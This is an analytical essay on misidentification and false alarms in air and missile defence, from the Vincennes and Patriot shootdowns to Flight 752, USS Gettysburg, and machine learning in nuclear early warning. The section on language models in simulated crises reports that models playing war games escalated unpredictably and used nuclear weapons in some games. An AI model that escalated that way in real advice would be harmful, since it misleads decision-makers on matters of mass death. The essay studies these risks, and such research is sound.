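After the crew began calling the aircraft an F-14, a sailor reported that it was descending towards the ship. The ship's recordings show that it was climbing steadily, had passed about 12,000 feet when the captain fired, and was transmitting a civilian code. Fogarty's team attributed the error to stress, fixation on the task and an unconscious distortion of the data to fit what the crew expected, which it called "scenario fulfillment". The displays made the error easier to make because the large screens did not show altitude, so someone had to compare successive numbers on a small one to tell whether an aircraft was climbing.

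The inquiry's account suggests that the crew never took in the correct information. Kahn and colleagues say the crew rejected it, which implies a deliberate choice. But the captain could not have weighed the computer's altitude against his sailors' opinion, because the figures he heard were already wrong.

The crew did look for other evidence of the aircraft's identity, but misread it. They thought an attack made sense, and had some political evidence for this. Of the four questions, they failed on whether the aircraft was behaving like an attacker, which was the one they could have answered from their own radar. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, could see the same aircraft and had judged it not to be a threat. Vincennes' captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and was directing a gun battle at the time.

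The official inquiry's papers connect the disaster to the Stark through the rules of engagement, the orders that state when a crew may fire. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, explained in his endorsement that commanders had received revised rules after the Stark. These made clear that commanders did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first and had an unambiguous duty to protect their ships. The change was a sensible response to a missed attack, but it made a false alarm more dangerous. The crew probably also had the Stark's 37 dead in mind, but the revised rules are firmer evidence of influence than a guess about what they were thinking.

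### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot system is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and shorter-range missiles. Its radar detects an object, a computer classifies it, and a crew in a control station supervises the launchers. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft that their computers had classified as missiles.

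The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight towards it. The crew fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, reports that the crew had about one minute to decide and lists eight factors that contributed to the mistake.

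The crew did seek confirmation by sending the aircraft an IFF query. They got no answer, but this added no new evidence because the computer had already used the lack of an answer as one of its criteria for the label. The lack of an answer was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit, and the inquiry found no firm evidence that it had responded to any query during the mission. The battery also had not loaded the codes for an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft were using.

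The computer's criteria for identifying an attack were far too broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado beginning a normal descent met them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have. Training was also too general, covering generic threats but not Iraq's weapons or how to recognise a false alarm. As a result, nobody prompted the crew to ask whether an Iraqi anti-radiation missile was likely to be there.

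The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of air traffic. The board considered that with a better picture, the crew would probably have identified the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. Waiting would probably also have prevented the error, because the aircraft's path was changing and the computer would have reclassified it.

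American investigators put more weight on the Tornado's transponder. They found that the crew had fired within existing procedures and rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but criticised the rules as too weak to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.

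### A second look that failed

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, later examined both shootdowns for the Army. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look.

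On 2 April, interference between radio signals produced a false track that the computer reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer supervising several batteries from battalion headquarters, wanted to be prepared to fire and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired by itself. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

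The precaution was supposed to give people time to check whether the missile was real, but a single order both prepared the launchers and removed the chance for a second check. Hawley thinks the tactical director either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot it in the rush. The crews also had no evidence of the missile beyond the computer's report. Querying the track with IFF could not show that it was false and caused by interference, because a real ballistic missile would not reply either.

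Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that military investigators had traced the loss of the jet to operators at two Patriot batteries. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because it believed he had enough evidence to stop the engagement after the launch. Hawley considers this judgment hindsight. He doubts that the crew knew they had hit an aircraft, and argues that both crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

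### Why the crews believed the label

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to intercept Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. In a nuclear war, commanders would also have tolerated a high risk of error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among airliners, friendly jets and drones. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, crews were instructed not to use the automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot seemed to have done well against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley thinks this apparent success made the Army complacent.

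The Army's own tests had already shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that developers did not fully correct the fault and that crew training did not cover it. Crews learned a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Army often put inexperienced people in important positions, and its investigators criticised the training for relying on "rote drills". They concluded that the system was "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

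Experimenters have produced this kind of automation bias in the laboratory, but the Patriot operators had much less freedom than a student who ignores a wrong recommendation. Their instructors had told them to trust the machine, and nobody had told them when it failed. They could not have sensibly judged how reliable it was without the test results.

Hawley had warned about the dangers of automation in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he had a personal interest in showing that the shootdowns were predictable. But the main findings do not depend on him. The British board also found that crews learned to trust the system, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reached a similar conclusion after its own inquiry.

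Trusting the label was riskier in Iraq than it might have been elsewhere because real targets were so rare. By the Board's figures, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in 30 days, while Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. The two mistaken shootdowns amounted to about 1 in 20,000 flights, but they made up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units.

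The type of label also mattered. Of the ten objects that these units engaged as ballistic missiles, nine were ballistic missiles. The only object they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. These numbers are small and leave out any false labels on which no crew fired, but they suggest that crews should have doubted an anti-radiation missile label much more than a ballistic missile label.

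IFF was a poor safeguard against either mistake. The Board called its performance very poor and noted that exercises had shown the problem many times. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports on an Army briefing which said that past tests in the region had positively identified too few aircraft. The briefing advised crews to operate manually and to avoid leaving a battery on its own.

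After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred the Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. The units did not fire again during the invasion. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get permission, so the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the fighting. No more missiles came, which he attributes to luck.

The Army later added similar incidents to its training and taught crews how to question the computer's labels. Hawley still considered the training too short in 2017 and reported that crews repeated the old mistakes in tests whenever events departed from the script. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, had found in 2010 that the system had become too complex for its operators' abilities and training.

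### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian airliner minutes after take-off, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. Its air defences were on high alert, but the authorities had not closed the airspace to civil flights.

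According to the final report of Iran's accident investigators, published in March 2021, the unit had moved a short distance during the night and its crew had failed to realign the radar with north. All its bearings were therefore wrong by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from Tehran's international airport, but it appeared to the operator to be approaching the capital from the south-west. He tried to report it to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. He fired without the order his procedures required, and fired again about half a minute later.

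The crew had just moved the unit, so they had a particular reason to check whether the system was reliable. Checking it against one known landmark or scheduled flight might have exposed the error. The operator tried to reach the coordination centre, which might have corrected him, but he received no answer and acted as if the centre had said yes. The alert state also influenced his decision, as a commander later said that the unit had received warnings of incoming cruise missiles.

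The same commander, General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said the operator had ten seconds to decide, but the investigators' timeline shows roughly 45 seconds between the operator's report of the target and the first launch. A Canadian government team examined the case in 2021 and found no evidence that the attack was premeditated. It thought the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a threat. It also complained that Iran had supplied little evidence for its account, so the misaligned radar is a plausible explanation, but outsiders have not been able to check it.

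### USS Gettysburg and later losses

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had classified them as anti-ship cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking the strike group that night. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

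Several sources that might have corrected the mistake were unavailable or unreliable. Link 16, the data network that shares aircraft positions between ships and planes, had been down for about three hours that evening. A radar aircraft overhead had radar trouble, and the cruiser had reduced its own radar coverage while a helicopter landed. The cruiser's IFF had failed intermittently for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the people on watch did not know it was not working, so they had no reason to discount the lack of a friendly reply.

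They also misjudged how plausible an attack was. The Houthis really were attacking, but people on the cruiser believed every friendly aircraft had already landed. If that had been true, anything flying towards the ships would have been hostile or at least foreign. If an officer gives a friendly aircraft a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it under Bayes' rule. The crew could have tested the belief directly by asking the carrier whether all its jets were on deck.

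The cruiser's crew was unlikely to know this without asking, because the ship had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning that night's mission. Even after a pilot radioed "Stop shooting at us", the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

Navy investigators concluded that the decision to fire was wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to the ship's captain, who lost his command. They also found the equipment deficient, and Navy officials said that the IFF fault affected other ships. The short public summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions only shortcomings in training, cohesion and "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not challenge the mistake strongly enough. It omits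 how little reliable information the crew had to support a challenge.

Returning aircraft are especially exposed to this kind of error because they descend towards the people defending their base or ship, much as an attacker might. The Tornado and the Gettysburg's targets were all doing this.

Recent losses have produced fewer official findings. In October 2025, President Vladimir Putin acknowledged that Russian air-defence missiles had exploded near an Azerbaijan Airlines jet in December 2024, during a Ukrainian drone attack. The aircraft crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 people. On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwait mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). People quoted in Air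 & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* said at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible, so a pilot rather than a missile crew may have made the mistake.

Another American aircraft apparently caused the loss of an F-16 over the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. The command's preliminary assessment, quoted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026), does not explain how the misidentification happened. Until investigators publish more, outsiders cannot tell which checks the Kuwaiti or American crews made.

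### The case for firing quickly

Crews can be killed before they finish checking a warning. A ship's radar 15 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying 3 metres above the water at a distance of about 23 kilometres. At 300 metres per second, the missile arrives in 77 seconds, and the ship's interceptor needs part of that time to reach it. The Stark's crew had an hour to consider the aircraft before it fired, then a minute or two to deal with its missiles.

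The argument is stronger for ballistic missiles. Hawley, despite his criticism of Patriot, writes that intercepting them is too complex and too fast for a person to control each step, and that a large salvo would overwhelm a crew that tried. He thinks operators who distrust the machine too much are also dangerous. The Defense Science Board's record supports him. Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended and intercepted at least eight, and none of the nine caused any damage or deaths. The missile-warning crews described earlier accept more false reports for the same reason, although their reports only send people to shelter.

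How sure a crew should be before firing depends on what else the object might be. If only lives are counted, a crew that risks killing two airmen to save ten of its own soldiers should fire at any probability of attack above 17 per cent, even though many of the labels it acts on will be false. If the object might instead be an airliner with 290 people on board, and a missed attack would kill 37 sailors, as it did on the Stark, the threshold rises to 89 per cent. The captain of the Vincennes was next to a busy civil air route, so he needed much stronger evidence than the crew of a battery in airspace that civil flights had left.

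Automatic fire is therefore easiest to justify when few harmless objects could produce the label and many real attackers are present. Iraq in 2003 did not meet these conditions, since there were thousands of friendly flights for every missile. During a heavy Iranian bombardment, a ballistic missile label is far more likely to be correct even before anyone checks it, and pausing over each one could lead to more deaths than it prevents. The bombardment does less to make aircraft labels credible if friendly fighters are flying through it. The three F-15Es went down on the third day of the war with Iran, while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking.

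## Machine learning in warning systems

The Patriot computers that mislabelled two friendly aircraft in 2003 followed criteria that engineers had written, so the British inquiry could read the criteria and see that they were too broad. Developers of a machine-learning classifier instead show it many labelled examples and adjust a large set of internal numbers until its labels mostly match those on the examples. The classifier may be more accurate, but an officer who doubts a label has no written criteria to look up.

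### What is in service and what is planned

American commanders say they use AI but reveal little about where. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they help analyse large streams of data. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes this and the previous commander's October 2024 statement that advanced AI gave "decision advantage". Strategic Command does much more than judge missile warnings, so neither statement shows that a machine-learning program now classifies launches.

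Admiral Richard Correll, the present head of US Strategic Command, has said that the first nation to use AI responsibly for sensing, planning and command could gain a "possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He wants AI to preserve human judgement and reduce the risk of miscalculation. These are aims rather than descriptions of equipment in use.

For missile warning, the public evidence mostly concerns plans. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes the existing American systems as semi-automated and discusses how AI could improve the processing, checking and presentation of warning data. Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization*, records that a national commission recommended in 2021 that AI assist with early warning, launch detection and "multi-sensor fusion", which means combining data from several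 sensors into one assessment. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes the integration of AI into nuclear systems as already under way.

Missile defence systems such as Patriot have classified targets automatically for decades. The Golden Dome programme, which President Trump announced in January 2025, would greatly expand American air and missile defences. The announcement leaves open what software will classify targets and how easily crews will be able to question its classifications.

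Chinese researchers have published more about methods. Richter and Tom cite several teams linked to the armed forces that use machine learning to combine data on a missile's characteristics from different sensors. One team, at a missile test complex in Xinjiang, wanted to make detection faster and more automatic. These papers do not show that China has put such a system into service.

### Few attacks to learn from

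Developers train an image classifier on millions of pictures, as the Arms Control Association's *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* explains. Warning satellites have recorded many rocket launches, from tests, space flights and recent wars, so a program can learn to recognise a burning rocket motor. Officers most need to know whether a launch is an attack, a test or an accident, but a program cannot learn the difference from real examples because nobody has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack.

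Developers can make up for the lack of data from real attacks by simulating them, but the program then learns the kind of attack that planners imagined. It may miss an attack that unfolds differently, or accept a false alarm that resembles the expected attack, as the test scenario of November 1979 did. Human officers have no experience of a nuclear attack either, but they can at least recognise that a situation is new and consult someone by telephone.

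Even perfect test results would also be limited evidence of reliability. Suppose a classifier had handled all 3,703 events behind the routine American conferences of 1979 and early 1980 without a false alarm. By a standard statistical rule, if a system makes no errors in n independent trials, the upper limit on its error rate at 95 per cent confidence is about 3/n, or roughly 1 in 1,200 here. At about 2,500 events a year, the classifier could still produce two false alarms a year. The record contains no nuclear attacks, so it sets no limit on the rate at which the classifier would miss them.

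The rule also assumes that future events will resemble past ones. When they do not, a classifier can be wrong and very confident. Many classifiers that choose between two labels calculate a score, s, and convert it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 4 gives a reported confidence of 98 per cent, and a score of 10 gives 99.995 per cent. If the brightest sources in a program's training data were rockets, the program may have learned to give brighter sources higher scores. Sunlight reflecting off a cloud at an unusual angle might be brighter than anything in that data, and the program could then report near certainty although it had never processed a similar case. For a similar reason, the Thule radar, a much older kind of machine, reported a near-certain attack when it detected the moon.

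Developers can add a second program that flags unfamiliar inputs. This helps with the kinds of unfamiliar input they thought to test it on.

### When the machine has already used the intelligence

Fusing data from several sensors reduces the effect of noise in any one of them, and the system can keep working if one fails. But according to Richter and Tom, operators in a hurry may simply rely on the combined result.

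Using machine learning to combine sensor data with intelligence would be a further step. NORAD's staff already combine the two, but a commander can ask them which source supports each part of their conclusion. If a program has used the intelligence to reach its conclusion, an officer who asks whether an attack makes sense now is no longer checking the program against separate knowledge, because both may be relying on the same mistaken report.

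Suppose intelligence wrongly suggests an attack on 5 per cent of days. A program that uses only sensors produces 200 false alarms over a long period, spread evenly across all days. The officer rejects every alarm on quiet days and accepts every alarm on days when intelligence suggests an attack. A second program also uses the intelligence. It requires stronger sensor evidence on quiet days, which cuts false alarms on those days by 90 per cent. On the other days it accepts weaker sensor evidence, which triples the false alarms on those days.

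| Illustrative false alarms | Program using sensors only | Program also using intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| On quiet days | 190 | 19 |
| On days when intelligence is wrongly alarming | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 200 | 49 |
| Accepted by the officer | 10 | 30 |

The second program has raised a quarter as many false alarms as the first, but the officer accepts three times as many false alarms from it. This is because it avoids nearly all the errors that political judgement would have caught, and the errors it still makes fit the officer's own expectations. Judgement stops 95 per cent of the first program's false alarms and 39 per cent of the second's.

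The second program's design is reasonable, because with good intelligence it would detect more of the real attacks that grow out of crises. It does harm when the intelligence contains errors that the officer also believes. RYAN, the Soviet search for signs of war, produced intelligence with errors of this kind.

A single displayed probability also does not show how much of it comes from the sensors. In the worked example, one satellite alarm in the crisis month gives a 31 per cent probability of attack. Reaching the same figure in ordinary times would take sensor evidence about 1,200 times as strong. If the officer then learns that the reports behind the crisis estimate were false, the crisis figure should fall to 0.04 per cent, while the ordinary-times figure should not change. An officer who sees only the total cannot make this correction, and may count the crisis twice by adding personal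 worry to a figure that already includes it.

American warning centres have long dealt with a simple form of duplicate reporting. Under the instruction that Hayes analyses, each event report travels over both a fast and a slow communications path, and software deletes the second copy so that nobody processes the event twice. These copies are easy to match, but two intelligence reports based on the same rumour are harder to match because they may share no words.

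Machine learning could also influence the assessment of alarms informally. In 2018 the German armed forces began a project called Preview, which was to predict crises and wars from sources such as market prices, social media and secret intelligence. The computer scientists Karl Hans Bläsius and Jörg Siekmann know of no connection between Preview and missile warning, but they point out that officials assessing an alarm might have access to such a forecast, and that a prediction of war could strongly affect their assessment.

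### Can anyone overrule it?

Bläsius and Siekmann, who have written about computers in early warning since the 1980s, think people would have little basis for overruling an AI system. In *KI in militärischen Frühwarnsystemen* (2021), they start from the data, which they call uncertain, vague and incomplete. A rule is uncertain if it has exceptions, such as the rule that a car's owner is the person using it. Signal properties such as brightness and size are vague because they have no sharp limits. Data are incomplete when an expected signal never arrives, perhaps because a missile has evaded the sensor.

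Programs can draw conclusions from warning data, but these conclusions are only probable. A program can detect a false conclusion only if that conclusion leads to a contradiction. It would therefore fail to recognise a false alarm whose details are all consistent with each other.

bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence* concludes that "the staff can only believe what the machine delivers." An automatic classification may rest on hundreds of features, and the program usually cannot give simple reasons for it. Even if it listed the features, nobody could check them in the few minutes officers have. Checking 300 features at two seconds each would take ten minutes, about as long as Petrov had to make his report.

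People can overrule a machine without understanding its reasoning if they have other evidence and time to obtain it. The officers who rejected the false attacks of June 1980 compared the multiplexer's message with the sensor data and spoke to NORAD, without studying the multiplexer's circuits. Petrov also rejected a false alarm without finding the error in his software. Bläsius and Siekmann's argument is therefore most convincing where a fused system has already combined the other evidence into its warning, or where a crew has no time to consult anyone else.

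They do not claim that people judge better than machines. They suggest that a computer might not have shot down the Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in 2020, because it could have considered the size of the radar echo and the civil flight plans, while the crew gave too much weight to the political tension. They also think a machine might have been more likely than Petrov to treat the 1983 alarm as real.

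A program might not have matched the airliner to its flight plan. If Iran's account is right, the radar's bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees, so the program would have searched the flight plans for an aircraft in the wrong part of the sky. It might still have detected that every airliner in the area appeared to be displaced by the same angle. In 1983, a program could have applied a rule that small attacks are implausible, but only if someone had thought of the rule beforehand.

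Bläsius and Siekmann conclude that humanity's survival must never depend on the decision of a single person or machine. They therefore reject any plan to launch before enemy missiles land, and do not think AI can make such a plan acceptable. This conclusion depends more on the consequences of a mistaken launch than on any feature of machine learning, so it would apply equally to the computers of 1980.

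Bläsius returned to the subject in a book published in February 2026. Marischka (2026), in *Wahrscheinlichkeiten dauerhaft größer Null*, quotes his claim that an event whose probability remains above zero is certain to happen eventually. This is true if the probability stays above some fixed level, but not if it shrinks fast enough. A constant yearly risk of 1 per cent gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one occurrence in a century, whereas if the risk began at 1 per cent and halved every year, the total would always stay below 2 per cent. Bläsius expects the opposite trend, in which an arms race leads to automatic decisions that people are less and less able to assess and correct.

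### A program that argues against the alarm

Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, proposes a program that would look for evidence that an alarm is false. Sankaran observes that in past incidents, individuals prevented disaster by offering another explanation for the data, often based on little more than a gut feeling. The program, trained on earlier false alarms, could compare each new alarm with them and give frightened decision-makers a reasoned case for restraint.

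A machine learning program could learn from thousands of routine false detections, and it might become very good at rejecting glare, aurora and falling debris. Serious false alarms would be much less useful for training, because the public record contains only a few, with causes as different as the moon, a test scenario, a faulty chip and a research rocket. Training on the first three would not have taught a program to recognise the fourth.

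Finding contradictions takes less training. Ordinary software could have flagged the erratic and conflicting missile counts of June 1980 almost immediately, if it ran on equipment the faulty chip could not affect. Machine learning might extend such checks to subtler patterns.

A program that disputes some alarms makes the others more convincing. Suppose it correctly disputes 90 per cent of false alarms and wrongly disputes 2 per cent of real attacks. If it disputes the crisis alarm in the worked example, the probability of an attack falls from 31 to 1 per cent. If it does not, the probability rises to 82 per cent. That rise is justified only if the program could have recognised the kind of fault that might have caused the alarm. If the cause is a new kind of fault, the lack of a dispute carries no information, and the officer's estimate should stay at 31 per cent.

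AI in early warning might also give people more time to decide. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that this extra time, if AI can provide it, could greatly reduce the risk of unintended escalation. Richter and Tom report that some Chinese analysts expect the same benefit, along with better data and fewer false alarms.

Machine learning seems able to save only a modest amount of time in warnings of long-range missiles. The computers in Marsh's timeline needed only half a minute to classify an event, and no software can shorten the wait for radar confirmation. Sankaran also expects AI to improve speed only incrementally. AI could help more by preparing a clear summary for the people on a conference call. It could also help more in regional warning, where half a minute may determine whether troops reach shelter.

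Commanders may not use the time they gain to check warnings. The Arms Control Association warns that faster processing allows faster operations, which may leave less room for human oversight. There are signs in China of a preference for speed over checking. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found more concern about missed detections than about false alarms. They also report that a research director in China's Rocket Force won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

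An adversary can also use AI against the plausibility check. bidt raises the possibility that attackers could feed false data into a warning system or use deepfakes to impersonate a superior in the conference that assesses an alarm. Telephoning a sensor site would also be a less reliable check if an attacker could convincingly imitate a colleague's voice.

### Language models in simulated crises

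Language models, the programs behind chatbots, might affect a warning less directly, by summarising reports or advising on an adversary's intentions. Researchers have mostly tested these models as players in war games.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five language models by having them run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. The models chose from a list of actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The simulations began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no initial conflict. All five models tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

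In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the 21 games, although all-out nuclear war was rare. No model gave in, even when losing. One model was restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

Games without human players cannot show whether people would have behaved differently. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but could be more aggressive and were sensitive to changes in the scenario.

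In these experiments, the models received a description of a crisis that was real within the game and had to choose a policy. They did not have to classify warnings, for example by deciding whether an infrared signal came from a rocket or a cloud. A 95 per cent rate of nuclear use is therefore not a false-alarm rate, and it cannot supply a likelihood ratio for an attack report. The rate also depends on the rules, available actions and instructions that the researchers wrote.

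The results matter more for the prior probability of an attack. A language model that expects rivals to escalate might overestimate that probability if officials asked it for an estimate. The games give some reason to suspect this, but a model's choices in a game are only indirect evidence of how it would judge someone else's intentions.

### Twenty seconds per name

Israel's use of AI to identify Hamas fighters is a disputed example of people approving a machine's output with very little checking. Marischka mentions it as a case in which the choice of a classification threshold has deadly consequences. The best-known account is Yuval Abraham's investigation in +972 Magazine, published in April 2024, which relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the Gaza war. One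 officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to make sure the person was a man. According to the officers, a check of a sample had found the system wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It said the system in question was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal and military criteria. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because the officers are anonymous and the military has not published records of individual reviews.

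If the officers' account is right, the review, which could take 20 seconds, had little value as a plausibility check. Nearly everyone on such a list would be a man, whether or not the system had identified a militant correctly. Confirming that a target was male therefore gives a likelihood ratio close to one, and a reviewer would learn almost nothing about whether the name belonged on the list.

The parallel with missile warning is limited because a missile crew has to hurry when it may be under attack, whereas the officers reviewing names were choosing whom to attack and could have taken longer. The officers attributed their haste largely to pressure to produce more targets. If so, human review can become a formality even when there is no incoming attack.

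### Commitments to human control

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that this was easy to agree on because neither leader would have considered handing the decision to a machine. The pledge still has some value because other governments can hold both countries to it. But it concerns the final decision, and a program that misclassifies sunlight as a missile would do its damage before leaders reach that point.

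In 2022, the United States, Britain and France made a broader commitment to maintain human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. An attack warning informs such a decision. The text does not define involvement, so an officer who glances at the system's fused assessment and passes it on might meet the requirement.

Wider agreement has been difficult. Chatham House proposes extending the American and Chinese commitment to all nuclear-armed states, or asking each leader for a separate declaration. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026, and that year's Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference ended without agreement. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nevertheless suggests that governments might find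 it easier to cooperate on AI in nuclear systems than on other nuclear questions.

At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. The appeal therefore binds none of the governments that operate these warning systems.

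American legislators have sought a firmer rule. According to Marischka, a 2023 bill would have barred federal funding for autonomous systems that could launch nuclear weapons without adequate human control. Like the 2024 pledge, it covered the launch of weapons but not attack warnings.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that human authority over launches will mean little until governments turn this broad political principle into operational safeguards. The Patriot shootdown of the Tornado in 2003 supports that view. The crew had a human in the loop, meaning someone who could approve or stop the machine's action, but they had little time and almost no evidence apart from the label the computer gave the aircraft.

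A president who receives a fused attack assessment could be in a similar position, with only a few minutes to decide and everyone on the call possibly reading from the same assessment. The president would be free to refuse, and every commitment to human control would be intact, but the only basis for refusing would be a general belief that an attack was unlikely, which the president may no longer hold in a crisis.

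## Measures that protect the check

A president who doubts an attack assessment needs time to investigate and evidence that the assessment did not use. Most proposed measures provide one of these. The public evidence for these measures comes mainly from past alarms, models and experiments on other tasks.

### Ordering a response for later

A government that plans to fire before impact has only minutes to check a warning. If it is willing to wait, it will learn that an alarm was false when nothing lands. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) argues for a middle course called "decide under attack", an idea it takes from Winnefeld. The president responds to a warning by ordering a delayed strike. The order may cover only some forces, for example missiles but not bombers, to limit escalation if the warning is false. Officers keep checking the warning, and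 the president cancels the strike if they find an error. If the attack is real and kills the president or cuts communications, crews still carry out the order.

The Soviet preliminary command that Podvig describes worked in a similar way, except that the reserve command post had to confirm nuclear explosions before it could order a launch. Falcone and colleagues would also accept other proof, such as agreement from more sensors. The difference matters if communications fail, because when an order stands until someone cancels it, a false alarm followed by a broken link ends in a launch. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge one version of this danger, in which an adversary feeds a convincing false attack into several systems and then disrupts communications. They argue that the delay and alternative channels would still allow a cancellation, since no warheads would have landed. This argument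 is good for an accident, but weaker for an adversary who has prepared to cut the alternative channels too.

Requiring an explosion as well would remove much of the risk, although explosion sensors also make errors. In October 1990, according to Barrett, American satellites registered an asteroid exploding over the Pacific as a possible nuclear detonation, and the Defense Department took months to establish what it was. Crews could guard against such errors by accepting only explosions that match the predicted time and place of impact.

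The main objection to waiting is that it may invite a first strike, since an attacker has less to gain from striking silos if it expects the missiles to launch before its warheads arrive. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 used this reasoning to defend the option of prompt launch. In *Prove It*, McDonnell (2018) replies that American submarines alone could destroy any attacker, so no leader could expect to benefit from a surprise attack. He also points out that the review never compared the risk of such an attack with the risk of a mistaken launch. Falcone and colleagues cite an analysis in which the United States has more warheads per target after a Russian first strike than before it, because many Russian silos would be empty.

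These replies are a good answer to the concern that weapons might not survive. Command is less certain to survive, and a delayed order helps with that problem because the president gives it while communications still work.

Russia has more reason to worry that its forces might not survive a disarming strike, and Barrett reports that some Russian analysts prefer launch on warning for this reason. He suggests that the United States consider using less accurate submarine warheads, or taking some land-based missiles off alert in a way Russia could verify. These steps could conflict with American guidance from 2013, which requires the ability to attack an enemy's nuclear forces.

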